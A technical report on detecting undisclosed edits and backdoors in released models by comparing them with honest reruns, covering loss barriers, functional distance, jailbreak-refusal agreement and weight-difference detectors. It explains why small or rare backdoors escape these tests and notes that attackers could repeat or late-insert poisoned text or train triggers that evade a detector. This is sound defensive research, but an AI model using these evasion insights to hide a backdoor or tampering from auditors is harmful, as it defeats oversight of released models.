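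An honest rerun on different hardware would not match exactly, because of rounding differences. These alone might well produce a barrier of about 0.15 nats if they also began at step 200, since three quite different texts all led to about that value. In Kwok and colleagues' image networks, the size of the initial change made almost no difference to how far two copies drifted apart, which supports this guess. The barrier could also be higher, because rounding differences recur at every step. If honest reruns had barriers between 0.11 and 0.19 nats, this test could not detect the changed row.

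A rerun with a different data order would probably end up even further away. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, trained a language model with 77 million weights, copied it at ten points in training and continued each pair of copies for 200 steps. After a tiny change to one copy's weights, the difference between the two copies' updates averaged about half an update's length. With different batch orders, it averaged 1.43 times an update's length. Two unrelated vectors of equal length differ by about 1.41 times their length, so the copies were moving in essentially unrelated directions.

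Weight distance could even make an honest rerun look worse than an altered model. If Speck and Shepard's weight vectors all have about the same length, and those from different seeds are at right angles, a distance ratio of 44.1 percent corresponds to a cosine of about 0.81 between an altered model and its twin. The honest rerun in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* ended much further from its original, at a cosine of 0.110, although in a test of three such runs the weights differed by only about 2.5 parts in a million after the first step. The comparison is rough because the models differ in size and the reruns diverged from the start.

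Before deciding what counts as a high barrier, a checker needs barriers from several honest reruns, made under the same conditions as the comparison with the release.

### One step, one row and no attack

Speck and Shepard tested one model size, one collection of text, one passage length and one changed row, and they made the change at only one step. Results from Liu and colleagues suggest that the timing could matter a great deal. In one 5,000-step run, Liu and colleagues changed a copy's weights by about one part in 100,000 at step 2,000. After another 200 steps, the copy's updates differed from the original's by 96 percent of their length. The same change at step 4,000 led to a difference of only 4 percent.

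The most sensitive checkpoint varied with the seed, coming at steps 1,500, 2,000 and 3,500 in three runs, and it wasn't the earliest one. Liu and colleagues didn't measure barriers, so their results don't show how high the barrier would be for a row changed at those steps. But they do make it risky to treat 0.148 nats as typical of a single changed row, or to assume that language models become steadily more stable during training.

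The inserted texts were also harmless. None was meant to plant a backdoor or make the model repeat a falsehood. The model seems to have forgotten at least the invented passage by the end of training. An attacker needs the planted behaviour to survive until release, so they would probably repeat the text in many rows or insert it late in training. Speck and Shepard expect larger or repeated changes to be easier to detect, but they didn't test any.

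## How differently two connected models can behave

In Speck and Shepard's experiment, the barrier showed that two training runs had diverged, but not what either model had learned. A checker with both models can examine that more directly by giving them the same inputs and comparing their responses. Functional distance is any measure of how much those responses differ. It is the second signal that might distinguish edited releases from honest ones.

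Functional distance has a practical advantage over any comparison of weights because it doesn't require aligning the networks' units first. Two networks that compute the same function with their units in a different order have a functional distance of zero. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, note that many functional measures need only a model's inputs and outputs.

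### Comparing answers and probabilities

The simplest measure is the disagreement rate, the share of inputs on which two models give different answers. If R and H label ten photographs and differ on two, the rate is 0.2.

How often two classifiers can disagree depends on their accuracy. Two that are each 90 percent accurate can disagree on at most 20 percent of inputs, when they never err on the same input. Two that are each 60 percent accurate can disagree on up to 80 percent. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, therefore divide the disagreement rate by the error rate. With ten classes and unrelated mistakes, two networks that are 90 percent accurate would disagree on about 19 percent of inputs, for a score of 1.9. Summers and Dinneen's image classifiers, which were about that accurate and had initial weights that differed by one bit, disagreed on 10.6 percent, for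 a score of about 1.1.

Disagreement ignores confidence, which matters for language models because their outputs are probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two such sets of probabilities, P and Q, by summing over all tokens y:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) × ln(P(y) / Q(y))

KL(P‖Q) is zero only when P and Q are identical. Suppose there are two possible tokens, and model R gives them probabilities of 90 and 10 percent while model H gives them 60 and 40 percent. Then KL(R‖H) is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4), or 0.226 nats. KL(H‖R) is 0.311 nats, so a checker has to state which model comes first.

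Geometric spread treats the two models alike. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, compute it by pooling the models: they average the log probabilities and rescale the result so that the probabilities add up to 1. The spread is the amount by which the pool's loss is lower than the models' average loss. For two models it simplifies to

spread = −ln Σ √(P(y) × Q(y))

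In the example, the sum is √0.54 + √0.04 = 0.935, which gives a spread of 0.067 nats. The pool gives the first token a probability of 78.6 percent. If that token is right, the two models have losses of 0.105 and 0.511, averaging 0.308. The pool's loss is 0.241, which is 0.067 lower than that average. If the second token is right, all the losses are higher, but the difference is still 0.067. A checker can therefore measure the spread on any text, even where there is no right answer.

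| Probabilities in R and H | Same top choice? | KL(R‖H) | KL(H‖R) | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90/10 and 60/40 | Yes | 0.226 | 0.311 | 0.067 |
| 51/49 and 49/51 | No | 0.0008 | 0.0008 | 0.0002 |

The disagreement rate would count only the second pair as different, although its probabilities are almost the same and the other measures show little difference. It makes sense to report both kinds of measure, and to compare language models on fixed text instead of on whole answers. Once two models choose a different token early in an answer, they are continuing different texts, so comparing the rest of the answer exaggerates the original difference.

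### Comparing internal activations

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares two models' internal activations. For each model, a researcher subtracts every unit's average activation, then tabulates how similar the activations are for each pair of inputs. CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables. It is 1 if both models arrange the inputs in the same pattern and 0 if the patterns are unrelated.

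Suppose each model has a single unit. On three inputs, its activations after subtracting the average are −1, 0 and 1 in R, and −1, −1 and 2 in H. With one unit, CKA is just the squared correlation:

CKA = (1 + 0 + 2)² / (2 × 6) = 0.75

Doubling all of H's activations or reversing their signs would leave the CKA at 0.75. In larger networks, CKA also does not change when the activations are rotated or the units are reordered, unlike the plain cosines Speck and Shepard computed between their GPT-2 twins. Kwok and colleagues express CKA as an angle, on which scale 0.75 is 41 degrees and completely unrelated patterns are 90 degrees apart.

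A low CKA score alone is weak evidence that two models behave differently because, as Klabunde and colleagues point out, models with similar outputs can have quite different activations. Measures of activation similarity also give conflicting results. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) reports that CKA and another measure identify different layers of two networks as the most alike.

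### What the blends add

The functional distance between R and H depends only on those two models. To see how behavior changes along the line between them, a checker measures each blend's distance from both R and H. The distance from R starts at zero and ends at the full distance between the models, and the distance from H does the reverse. Fort and colleagues mapped agreement in this way across a plane of weight space containing two separately trained networks.

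The two curves show where on the line the answers change and which blends give answers that neither model would give. Suppose R and H disagree on 10 of 100 inputs. If the midpoint blend matches at least one of them on every input, its disagreements with R and with H add up to exactly 10. If it disagrees with each of them on 8 inputs, the total is 16, and the extra 6 must come from new answers. Each new answer adds 2 to the total where R and H agree and 1 where they disagree, so the blend gives between three and six new answers.

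*Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) describes a stricter form of connectivity that would rule out many of these new answers. It requires that, at every layer, a blend's activations be proportional to the same blend of the two models' activations. Every blend then correctly classifies any input that both models get right, because the right class has the highest score in both models and so also in any weighted average of their scores.

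The answer for those inputs can change partway between R and H. If R scores the right class 3 points above the highest-scoring other class and H scores it 1 point below, the margin in the blend is 3 − 4α, and the answer changes from right to wrong at α = 0.75. For other inputs the answer changes from wrong to right, and the two kinds of change can cancel in the average.

### How a level loss curve can hide a difference

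An extreme case needs only two yes-or-no questions. R gives the right answer a probability of 90 percent on the first question and 40 percent on the second, and H does the opposite. Both models have an average loss of 0.511 nats. If the midpoint blend has the average of their log probabilities, it gives the right answer a probability of 71 percent on both questions, and its loss is 0.342 nats. The loss is lower at the midpoint than at either end, so the barrier is zero, even though the two models disagree on 100 percent of the questions.

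The depth of that dip, about 0.17 nats, is the geometric spread between R and H. Real blends of weights don't behave exactly like a pool of outputs, but the definition of the spread gives an exact relation at the midpoint:

rise above the chord = (loss of the blend − loss of the pool) − spread

A flat curve therefore has two possible explanations. The models may be nearly identical, so that the spread between them and the damage from blending their weights are both close to zero. Or they may differ, with a spread large enough to offset that damage. Measuring the spread directly distinguishes the two cases.

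### Networks in one basin with different mistakes

Yunis's doctoral thesis, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), which includes experiments from 2022, presents evidence that connected image networks do differ in this way. Yunis trained many copies from each branch point and tested random averages of all the finished copies. Once the branch point was late enough, these averages nearly always had a lower training loss than the nearest copy, whereas random changes to a copy's weights almost always made it worse.

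Yunis then counted the training images that every copy classified correctly. Unless the networks had learned the training set perfectly, this count was well below the number that a typical copy classified correctly. The predicted labels of many images can seemingly change without raising the average loss.

The count of shared correct answers makes any two copies look more different than they are, because it can fall but never rise as more copies are added. Ten networks that are each 90 percent accurate and make unrelated mistakes would all be right on only 35 percent of images, but any two of them would both be right on 81 percent. Yunis also found that copies from separate basins shared even fewer correct answers, and the same effect could explain part of that drop. It can't explain the main result, because if connected copies all made the same mistakes, the count would equal their accuracy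 however many copies there were.

Kwok and colleagues also found differences in activations between pairs of networks with no barrier between them. The pairs had a CKA angle above zero, which they attribute to different performance on individual examples. In their small image networks, a larger angle meant a larger benefit from combining the two networks' outputs, as one would expect if the networks made different mistakes. That benefit didn't appear in vision transformers they fine-tuned on images from 100 classes.

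Fort and colleagues emphasize similarity instead. They sampled networks around a single trained solution in four ways, and these networks made much more similar predictions than networks from separate random starts did. The two findings are compatible because networks with a shared history can behave much more alike than unrelated ones and still disagree on many inputs. A checker therefore needs to know how much they still differ.

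### The branching law

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured this in language models that predict text one byte (roughly one character) at a time. The models had between 0.8 million and 170 million weights, and each trained on 200 bytes of text per weight. The researchers copied each model at four points in training. Each copy kept the optimizer's internal state and trained on the same remaining data in a different order. They then compared the difference between the original and the copy with that between two models that had different starting weights and different data orders throughout.

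The later the branch point, the smaller the spread. A simple formula fits the share of the independent runs' spread that a pair loses by branching at step b of a run of length T:

share lost = 0.857 × (b/T)^0.445

If two runs branch 2.5 percent of the way through training, 0.025^0.445 is 0.194 and the pair loses 16.6 percent of the spread, keeping about 83 percent. If they branch halfway through, 0.5^0.445 is 0.735 and the pair loses 63.0 percent, keeping about 37 percent.

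| Training before the branch | Spread kept, from the formula | Spread kept, measured in five model sizes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 91.9% | 89.9–94.9% |
| 2.5% | 83.4% | 83.0–88.5% |
| 12.5% | 66.0% | 65.9–70.0% |
| 50% | 37.0% | Not measured |
| 62.5% | 30.5% | 24.7–38.3% |

The formula was fitted on recent web text and the ranges were measured on a collection of educational pages, so the small mismatches are unsurprising. The fit leaves out the smallest model, whose earliest branch differed from the original slightly more than an independent run did.

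The formula can't hold to the very end of training, where it predicts that 14 percent of the spread would remain between two copies that never separated, even though they would be identical. Each model size also had only one original run and one independent run for comparison. At the latest branch point, the share of the spread that remained rose with model size, from 25 percent at 2.7 million weights to 38 percent at 170 million. Large models that branch late might therefore keep more of the spread than the formula predicts.

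Average loss does not show how differently two models behave. In one of the small models, the late-branching pair and the independent pair both had an average loss of 1.542 bits per byte, but the independent pair's spread was four times as large. Similar weights don't guarantee similar behavior either. The final weights of the latest branches had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 with those of the originals, yet the spread within these pairs was still at least a quarter of the spread between unrelated runs.

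Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted the spread, not loss barriers, so any comparison with the barrier experiments is an inference across different networks and tasks, though still a suggestive one. In Frankle and colleagues' experiments, pairs of small image classifiers were connected if they branched after the first 1.5 to 3 percent of training. If byte-level models become connected at a similar stage, pairs that branch at 2.5 percent would already share a basin but keep about five-sixths of the functional difference between unrelated runs.

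A checker who repeats only a LoRA fine-tuning will probably see a smaller difference. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues froze the models at the latest branch point and trained pairs of adapters on the remaining text, the spread between paired adapters was only 9 to 18 percent of the spread between independent runs. The small number of trainable weights may not fully explain this, because the adapters also used different optimizer settings from the full copies.

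### Agreement on which prompts to refuse

Developers fine-tune chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets around this training. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* reports how much separately trained models agree on which jailbreaks they refuse. The researchers collected 20 answers from each model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, calculated how often the model failed to refuse each prompt, and correlated these rates between models.

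A rate based on 20 answers is noisy, so even two practically identical models had a raw correlation of only about 0.945. The researchers correct for this noise, so a corrected value of 1 means two models agree with each other as closely as each agrees with itself.

| What the two models have in common | Correlation |
|---|---|
| One pretraining run, and the same order of fine-tuning data | 0.9999 |
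| One pretraining run, with fine-tuning data in different orders | 0.984 |
| Starting weights, pretraining data and data order, but separate runs | 0.844 |
| Pretraining data only | 0.811 |
| Neither a pretraining run nor pretraining data | 0.779 |

All the models had a billion weights and the same safety training. The figures 0.984, 0.811 and 0.779 are averages over 25 pretraining datasets, and the other two come from a single dataset.

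These results suggest that an edit would be hard to detect by repeating the pretraining. An honest rerun with the same starting weights and data order has a correlation of about 0.84 with the original, while a model trained on a different collection of text still reaches 0.779. Most undisclosed changes to the data would be far smaller than replacing the whole collection. Repeating only the fine-tuning is much more promising, because honest copies agreed almost perfectly when the data was in the same order. Even a modest change in behaviour could therefore be detectable.

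A correlation can also miss a change that affects every prompt equally. If one model refuses three prompts 30, 60 and 90 percent of the time, and another refuses them 20, 50 and 80 percent of the time, their refusal rates correlate perfectly even though the second model refuses every prompt less often. Comparing the average rates as well would reveal the difference.

### How far apart honest reruns are

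The jailbreak study makes nearly the same comparison a checker would. The researchers took a published model from DataDecide, a public family of language models for studying training data, and pretrained it twice more from its original starting weights. They then gave the published model and both reruns the same safety training. On jailbreak prompts, the published model correlated with the reruns at 0.839 and 0.842, and the reruns correlated with each other at 0.851. The gap between 0.839 and 0.851 is within the margin of error.

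On harmless prompts, the published model had correlations of 0.793 and 0.825 with the reruns, which again agreed better with each other, at 0.839. This time the gap between the lowest and highest correlations, 0.047, has a 95 percent interval of 0.027 to 0.066. A checker who relied on that interval would have flagged the published model, although nothing suggests that anyone had edited it. The interval covers only the uncertainty from the choice of prompts, not the variation between reruns or any effect of the different hardware and software the researchers used. On these prompts, the three runs with the same seed agreed less on average than runs with different seeds, at 0.819 against 0.851.

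A functional distance between a release and a rerun is therefore not suspicious by itself. As with the barrier, the checker first needs a baseline from several honest reruns that start from the same point in training as the rerun being tested.

That baseline also has to come from the same kind of input as the test, since Klabunde and colleagues warn that similarity on one set of inputs doesn't guarantee similarity on another. McCoy and colleagues' BERT models, for example, agreed on most ordinary sentence pairs but differed widely when the subject and object swapped places. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that the spread between unedited language models could be several times larger on specialized text such as chess games, chemical formulas and formal proofs than on web text. A checker who took the baseline from web pages but tested the release on proofs could therefore mistake an ordinary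 difference for an edit. Testing only on web pages, however, could miss an edit that changes behaviour only on rare inputs.

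## Why a small edit barely changes the barrier

The second premise is that an honest rerun of an edited release ends in a different basin. Speck and Shepard's changed row of text already counts against this, and two short calculations suggest that the problem is more general. The height of a barrier depends on how far apart two models are and how sharply the loss curves between them. An edit to the finished weights usually changes both much less than training noise does.

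### How curvature limits a barrier

A hump can form only where the loss curves downwards. Take two models a distance d apart, and let f(s) be the loss after travelling a distance s along the straight line between them. The curvature is the second derivative of f, which is negative where the loss bends downwards. If the curvature never falls below −k, then

f(s) − chord(s) ≤ ½ks(d − s) ≤ kd²/8

To prove the first step, subtract its right side from its left:

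g(s) = f(s) − chord(s) − ½ks(d − s)

The chord is straight, so its curvature is zero, and the last term has curvature +k. The curvature of g is therefore the curvature of f plus k, which is never negative. A curve that never bends downwards can't rise above the straight line between its ends. Since g is zero at both ends, it is never positive. The second step holds because s(d − s) is largest at the midpoint, where it is d²/4.

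An upside-down parabola reaches this limit exactly, which is why the same formula appeared earlier for the GPT-2 models. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* gives the limit for the equal blend of two models, but assumes that the loss is nearly flat around both, as it is when training has finished. The proof above doesn't need that assumption, so a checker can use it even if the publisher changed the weights after training.

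The same limit implies that if two models a distance d apart have a barrier of height b between them, the curvature is −8b/d² or lower somewhere on the line connecting them. Speck and Shepard's altered models and their twins have an average barrier of 0.148 nats and an average distance of 235, which gives about −0.00002 nats per unit of distance squared.

Suppose a publisher changes the finished weights by a distance of 5. If the loss between the original and edited weights bends no more sharply than that, the barrier is at most 0.00007 nats. A barrier of 0.1 nats would require curvature about 1,500 times as strong. The loss curves much more sharply in some directions than in others, so this doesn't rule out a visible barrier from an edit of length 5, but the curvature along that edit would have to be unusually strong.

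### Adding an edit to one endpoint

The checker has only the edited weights, so the relevant quantity is how much the barrier between the release and a rerun changes when the publisher adds an edit e to the original weights O. Every blend with the rerun H then shifts by a fraction of the edit:

(1 − α)(O + e) + αH = [(1 − α)O + αH] + (1 − α)e

Let G be the greatest length of the gradient anywhere in the region these shifts cross, which is the triangle with corners at O, O + e and H. Within that region, moving a distance x changes the loss by at most Gx. If |e| is the length of the edit:

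1. The loss of the blend at α changes by at most (1 − α)G|e|.
2. The loss of the release changes by at most G|e|, so the chord at α changes by at most (1 − α)G|e|.
3. The rise is the blend's loss minus the chord, so it changes by at most 2(1 − α)G|e|.

No point on the curve can therefore rise or fall by more than 2G|e| relative to the chord, and neither can the barrier.

This guarantee is weak. In Speck and Shepard's runs, the gradient of a training batch had a length of about 0.52 at step 200. If G had that value, an edit of length 5 could change the barrier by up to 5.2 nats, which is more than the average barrier between two different seeds. The change would reach that limit only if the gradient had length G and was parallel to the edit everywhere, and the edit raised the loss of the blend while lowering the loss of the release, or the reverse.

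A closer estimate for short edits is

change in the rise ≈ (1 − α)(gradient at the blend − gradient at O) · e

If the two gradients are equal, the edit moves the curve and the chord by the same amount and the barrier stays the same. Otherwise, the barrier changes only through the component of their difference that lies along the edit. In a network with 124 million weights, a vector's component along a random direction is typically about 1/11,000 of the vector's length. For a gradient difference of length 0.52 and an edit of length 5 in a random direction, the rise at the midpoint would change by about 0.0001 nats.

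Deliberate edits don't point in random directions. For an edit to change the rise at the midpoint by 0.03 nats, the gradient difference would need a component of 0.012 along the edit, or about 2 percent of the gradient's length at step 200. That is possible, so the calculation doesn't rule out a noticeable effect from some short edits. But an edit doesn't have to align this way, and the second premise holds only if it does every time.

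### An edit of length 5 beside training noise

No one has published the distance between a large released model and an honest rerun of it from an early checkpoint. The distance of 235 in Speck and Shepard's experiment is a reasonable stand-in for a small model. If an edit of length 5 is at right angles to an honest displacement of 235, the total distance is

√(235² + 5²) = √55,250 = 235.05

It is reasonable to assume that unrelated directions in weight space are at right angles. Even if the edit pointed directly away from the rerun, the distance would be only 240.

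The table shows how the barrier would grow with longer edits at right angles to the noise, assuming the loss bends equally sharply along the old and new lines. Under that assumption, the barrier is proportional to the squared distance.

| Length of edit | Distance from rerun | Barrier (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 235.0 | 0.1479 |
| 5 | 235.05 | 0.1480 |
| 50 | 240.3 | 0.155 |
| 100 | 255.4 | 0.175 |
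| 123 | 265.2 | 0.188 |

The highest of the 24 barriers in the experiment was also 0.188 nats. On these assumptions, an edit would have to be more than half as long as the honest displacement to raise an average pair's barrier to that level.

The calculation doesn't apply in the same way to edits to the training data, because later training can enlarge their effect, as it did with the changed row. If training noise grows as much, the checker can't tell which of the two large displacements came from the edit.

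### Rare behaviour in an average loss

An edit can also make a large difference to a few outputs without affecting the average. Suppose it adds 10 nats to the loss on one token in a million and changes nothing else. The model then gives the right token about 22,000 times less probability than before on those occasions, but the average loss rises by only

10 / 1,000,000 = 0.00001 nats

For each of Speck and Shepard's texts, the barriers had a standard deviation of 0.016 to 0.025 nats across seeds, more than a thousand times the effect of the edit. The edit would have to add 10 nats to one token in every 500 to raise the average by 0.02 nats.

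The test text also has a good chance of containing no affected tokens. Speck and Shepard measured loss on 524,288 tokens. If the affected tokens are scattered at random, a sample of that size has a 59 percent chance of containing none. A backdoor that needs a particular phrase has no effect on text without that phrase, however much text the checker uses.

Even when affected tokens do appear, their extra loss may not add to the barrier, because the chord already includes the release's loss. If the extra loss on a token falls steadily from 10 nats at the release to 5 at the midpoint and zero at the rerun, it adds nothing to the barrier. If it disappears within the first tenth of the line, the loss on that token is below the chord for the later blends, which slightly lowers the measured barrier.

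Rare behaviour likewise has little effect on average functional distance. The checker could avoid this by measuring the loss only on text that triggers the behaviour, but would first have to know what that text is.

### Why fine-tuned models stay connected to their starting point

The second premise fails for some much larger changes too. Instruction tuning turns a model that continues text into one that answers questions. A user would notice the difference immediately, yet the straight line between the two models' weights often has no barrier.

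In *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, Wang (2026) tested this on Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and two sizes of Qwen2.5. For all four, the loss on encyclopedia text fell steadily from the instruction-tuned model to the original, whose loss was 0.04 to 0.09 nats lower. The test used only about 12,000 tokens per model, but a large barrier would probably still have shown up.

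The limit kd²/8 helps explain this, because fine-tuning moves the weights only a short way. Instruction tuning changed the weight matrices of Qwen2.5-7B by an average of 1.5 percent of their length. An edit of length 5 would be about 1.3 percent of the length of Speck and Shepard's weight vectors, if vectors from different seeds are equally long and at right angles. So an edit that is tiny compared with training noise can be about as large, relative to the model, as the change from instruction tuning.

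The direction of movement also matters. *Linear Mode Connectivity in Multitask and Continual Learning* (2020) argues that if the loss on an old task stays low along the line to a new solution, the line must run in directions where that loss has little curvature. In its experiments, the loss on the first task stayed low on the way to networks trained on several tasks together, but rose on the way to networks trained on new tasks one after another. The curvature was also low at the start of the line to the sequentially trained networks, but it changed before the line reached them.

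Wang also found exceptions. On the line from the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-1B to its original, the loss rose by about 2.7 nats. It rose by 6.7 to 7.8 nats for two versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B that had received long additional training on code or mathematics. These figures measure the rise from the further-trained model's own loss, not from the chord, so part of each may be the difference in loss between the two ends. The specialized models had also moved much further from their originals, with cosines of 0.75 or less, compared with above 0.99 for the instruction-tuned models. A publisher who secretly gave a model long additional training might therefore leave a barrier that the test could detect.

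Changing only the training method may leave no such sign. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) compares pairs of trained states that produce the same behaviour. In one test, 11 models learned to answer in French, German or Spanish, once from correct answers and once by imitating a model instructed to use that language. At the midpoint between the two versions, more than 87% of answers were in the right language in all 33 cases. This measures behaviour, not loss, but it suggests that a publisher could describe one method, use the other and still pass.

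Some developers rely on the connection to undo side effects of fine-tuning. *Losing the name before the box* (2026) reports that blending a fine-tuned object detector's weights with those of its pretrained parent recovered some of the performance it had lost on objects outside its new vocabulary. Blending alone raised its scores by 6.28 and 2.74 points in two tests.

### Image models that rely on different cues

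The best evidence for the second premise comes from Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023). *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* examines whether two models can be linearly connected if they reach the same answers by different means, for example if one recognizes an animal by its shape and the other by its usual background.

Lubana and colleagues added an artificial cue to ordinary image datasets to control what the models learned. In one version of CIFAR-10, they added a small box whose position depended on the image's correct label. Networks trained on these images learned to rely on the box because it was easier to use than the picture itself. They trained other networks on the same pictures without boxes. They tested both kinds of network on images with the box, without it, with the box in a random position, and with the box in place but a different picture behind it.

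"Mechanistic Mode Connectivity" calls two models mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave both unaffected. In its experiments, some networks trained on images containing a box whose position indicated the class. Moving the box greatly reduced the accuracy of networks that relied on it, but did not affect networks trained without it. Trained curves of high accuracy connected the two kinds of network, but straight lines did not, even after permutation alignment.

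Separately trained networks often have a barrier between them anyway, so this comparison can't by itself show that the cue was responsible. The fine-tuning experiments are more convincing. Lubana and colleagues fine-tuned networks that relied on the box, using images without it. With small or medium learning rates, the fine-tuned networks usually stayed linearly connected to the original ones and still relied on the box. With a large learning rate, a barrier appeared and the networks stopped using the box.

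A related experiment shows how little gentle fine-tuning can change. The researchers trained networks on CIFAR-10 with boxes in 60 percent of the images, then fine-tuned them on 2,500 images without boxes. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with a method that deliberately creates a barrier between the old and new networks and trains the new one to respond similarly with and without the box.

| Test images | Ordinary fine-tuning, low learning rate | Fine-tuning that creates a barrier |
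|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.8% | 74.1% |
| Box in the usual position | 98.7% | 71.5% |
| Box in a random position | 17.5% | 73.4% |
| Box kept, picture replaced | 90.1% | 8.8% |

In the last row, the correct answer is the one the box indicates, so a low score means the network doesn't rely on the box. Both methods do about equally well on ordinary pictures, but only the second removes that reliance.

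The box affected how the networks classified almost every image that contained one, and the barrier is a good test for changes that thorough. But an edit that changes the answers to a few questions can leave the model's main way of working intact, so the barrier can miss it.

### Why a flat path does not show that two models work alike

Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if two models can't be linearly connected, even after alignment, they must be mechanistically dissimilar. This means that mechanistically similar models can always be linearly connected, after alignment if necessary. The second premise depends on the converse, that mechanistically dissimilar models can never be linearly connected. The conjecture doesn't imply this, so it could be true even if the second premise is false.

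A model with two weights shows how. Let x₁ be 1 or −1 according to the shape in a picture, and let x₂ be 1 or −1 according to the background. In the data, shape and background always agree, and the right answer is their shared value. The model computes

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Model A has weights (1, 0) and uses only the shape. Model B has weights (0, 1) and uses only the background. A blend has weights (1 − α, α) and always gives the right answer because x₁ and x₂ are equal, so the loss is zero along the whole line between A and B. On a picture where they differ, with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, model A outputs 1 and model B outputs −1.

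Lubana and colleagues mention linear models of this kind and write that their claims "do not preclude possible linear connectivity of mechanistically dissimilar models". However, *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* credits them with showing that a low-loss line implies similar mechanisms, which is the converse of their conjecture.

They think such exceptions are mostly theoretical, and they prove a limited result that supports the second premise. It applies to networks with one hidden layer and zero loss, on data where two cues each predict the answer perfectly. If one network uses a simple cue and the other uses a more complex one, no reordering of hidden units makes them linearly connected. A line of zero loss would require matching hidden units to switch on for the same inputs in both networks, but cues of different complexity switch units on in different patterns. In a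 small experiment, two networks that used the complex cue could be connected after alignment, but neither could be connected to a network that used the simple one.

The theorem supports the second premise, but it doesn't help much with rare edits. It shows that the loss must rise above zero somewhere on the line, but the rise may be too small to measure. It also compares two different ways of solving the whole task, whereas a tampered model and an untampered one may solve the task in the same way and differ only on inputs that the test data doesn't contain.

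### Repairing tampered models along a curve

A path between models can remove hidden behaviour even when it doesn't reveal it. Zhao, Chen and colleagues started with pairs of image classifiers that contained backdoors in *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness* (2020). On CIFAR-10, the two tampered networks misclassified 15 and 13 percent of ordinary images, compared with 12 percent for an untampered one, so the backdoors were hard to detect from ordinary accuracy.

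Zhao and colleagues used a small set of clean images to train a curved path between the two networks, then tested the network a tenth or a fifth of the way along it. They compared this network with a tampered one that they had fine-tuned on the same images.

| Task and number of clean images | Accuracy on the curve | Backdoor success on the curve | Accuracy after fine-tuning | Backdoor success after fine-tuning |
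|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2,500 | 88% | 1.1% | 84% | 1.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 50 | 63% | 2.5% | 46% | 2.8% |
| House numbers, 250 | 89% | 4.3% | 89% | 63% |

Both methods nearly eliminated the backdoor on CIFAR-10, but the curve preserved more accuracy. On photographs of house numbers, fine-tuning with 250 images left most of the backdoor in place. Moving the weights in random directions on CIFAR-10 reduced accuracy to 21 to 24 percent, and the backdoor still worked more than 90 percent of the time.

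This is encouraging for a user who has a suspicious model and some trustworthy data. Zhao and colleagues also got the method to work with only one tampered network, by fine-tuning a copy on clean data and training a curve between the copy and the original.

These experiments mostly count against the barrier test as a way to detect a backdoor. The backdoor could almost vanish within a tenth of the path while accuracy on ordinary images stayed about the same, so a graph of ordinary performance would not have shown where the behaviour changed. The researchers could see the change because they knew the trigger and tested for it. Their path was also a curve trained on clean data, whereas the checker's path is an untrained straight line. The experiments don't show whether a straight blend of a tampered release and an honest rerun would lose a backdoor as quickly.

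### Reading an edit from the weights

An edit that barely affects the barrier can still be easy to find in the weights if the checker knows the edit's direction. With an honest displacement of 235, the edit of length 5 adds only 0.05 to the total distance. But if the checker measures only movement along the edit's direction, the edit contributes its full length of 5. The honest displacement contributes about 0.02 if it is noise spread evenly over 124 million dimensions, so the edit is more than 200 times larger than the noise in that direction.

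In practice, noise isn't spread evenly and the checker doesn't know the exact direction. Two studies from 2026 address this by subtracting a trusted base model from the suspect model and comparing the difference with known examples of fine-tuning.

In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) looked for backdoors in small language models without running the suspect model. Khilar scored every token in the vocabulary by how strongly the change in the weights acts on it. These raw scores are nearly useless, because two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same model produced rankings with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compared each score with the scores from a few clean fine-tunes. In 14 of 14 ordinary cases, the token that stood out most was part of the real trigger.

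Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026, *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*) looked for a broader change, fine-tuning that teaches a model to comply with harmful requests. They made reference models by fine-tuning on harmful compliance, refusals or ordinary useful tasks, then scored a suspect model by how closely its update resembled those of the harmful reference models. The score nearly always rose as the share of harmful examples increased from 0 to 100 percent, with rank correlations of 0.986 to 0.992 in four models of 7 to 8 billion weights.

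They compared this score with the size of the update alone. Each figure below is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful model scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Test | Comparison with references | Size of update alone |
|---|---|---|
| Same data source as the references | 0.911 | 0.709 |
| Same prompts, but compliance or refusal as the answer | 0.988 | 0.744 |
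| Different source of harmful data | 1.000 | 0.643 |
| Entirely new data | 0.9998 | 0.704 |

The second row is the most informative because the two groups of models were trained on the same prompts in the same order and differed only in the answers they learned. The direction of the update almost perfectly predicts which answers a model learned, but its size is a weak predictor.

Both methods need trusted base weights and other models fine-tuned from them, and Bao and colleagues' method also needs examples of the kind of harm it is meant to find. A checker may not have these. Khilar tested only small models on an artificial task, and found that someone who knows the method can train a backdoor that evades it. Subtracting a base model removes everything the two models have in common, so neither method could find tampering already present in the base.

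## Building a test of a released model

The checker needs several honest reruns to judge whether a barrier is unusually high. The simplest way to use them is to compare every pair of models and see whether the released model stands out.

### The procedure

1. Choose the checkpoint from which every rerun will start. It should come after training has become stable and before any stage that the checker has reason to doubt.
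2. Train m models from that checkpoint to the end with the published recipe, each with its own random data order.
3. If the models' units may be in different orders, align them with a method that uses only the weights, and treat every pair in the same way.
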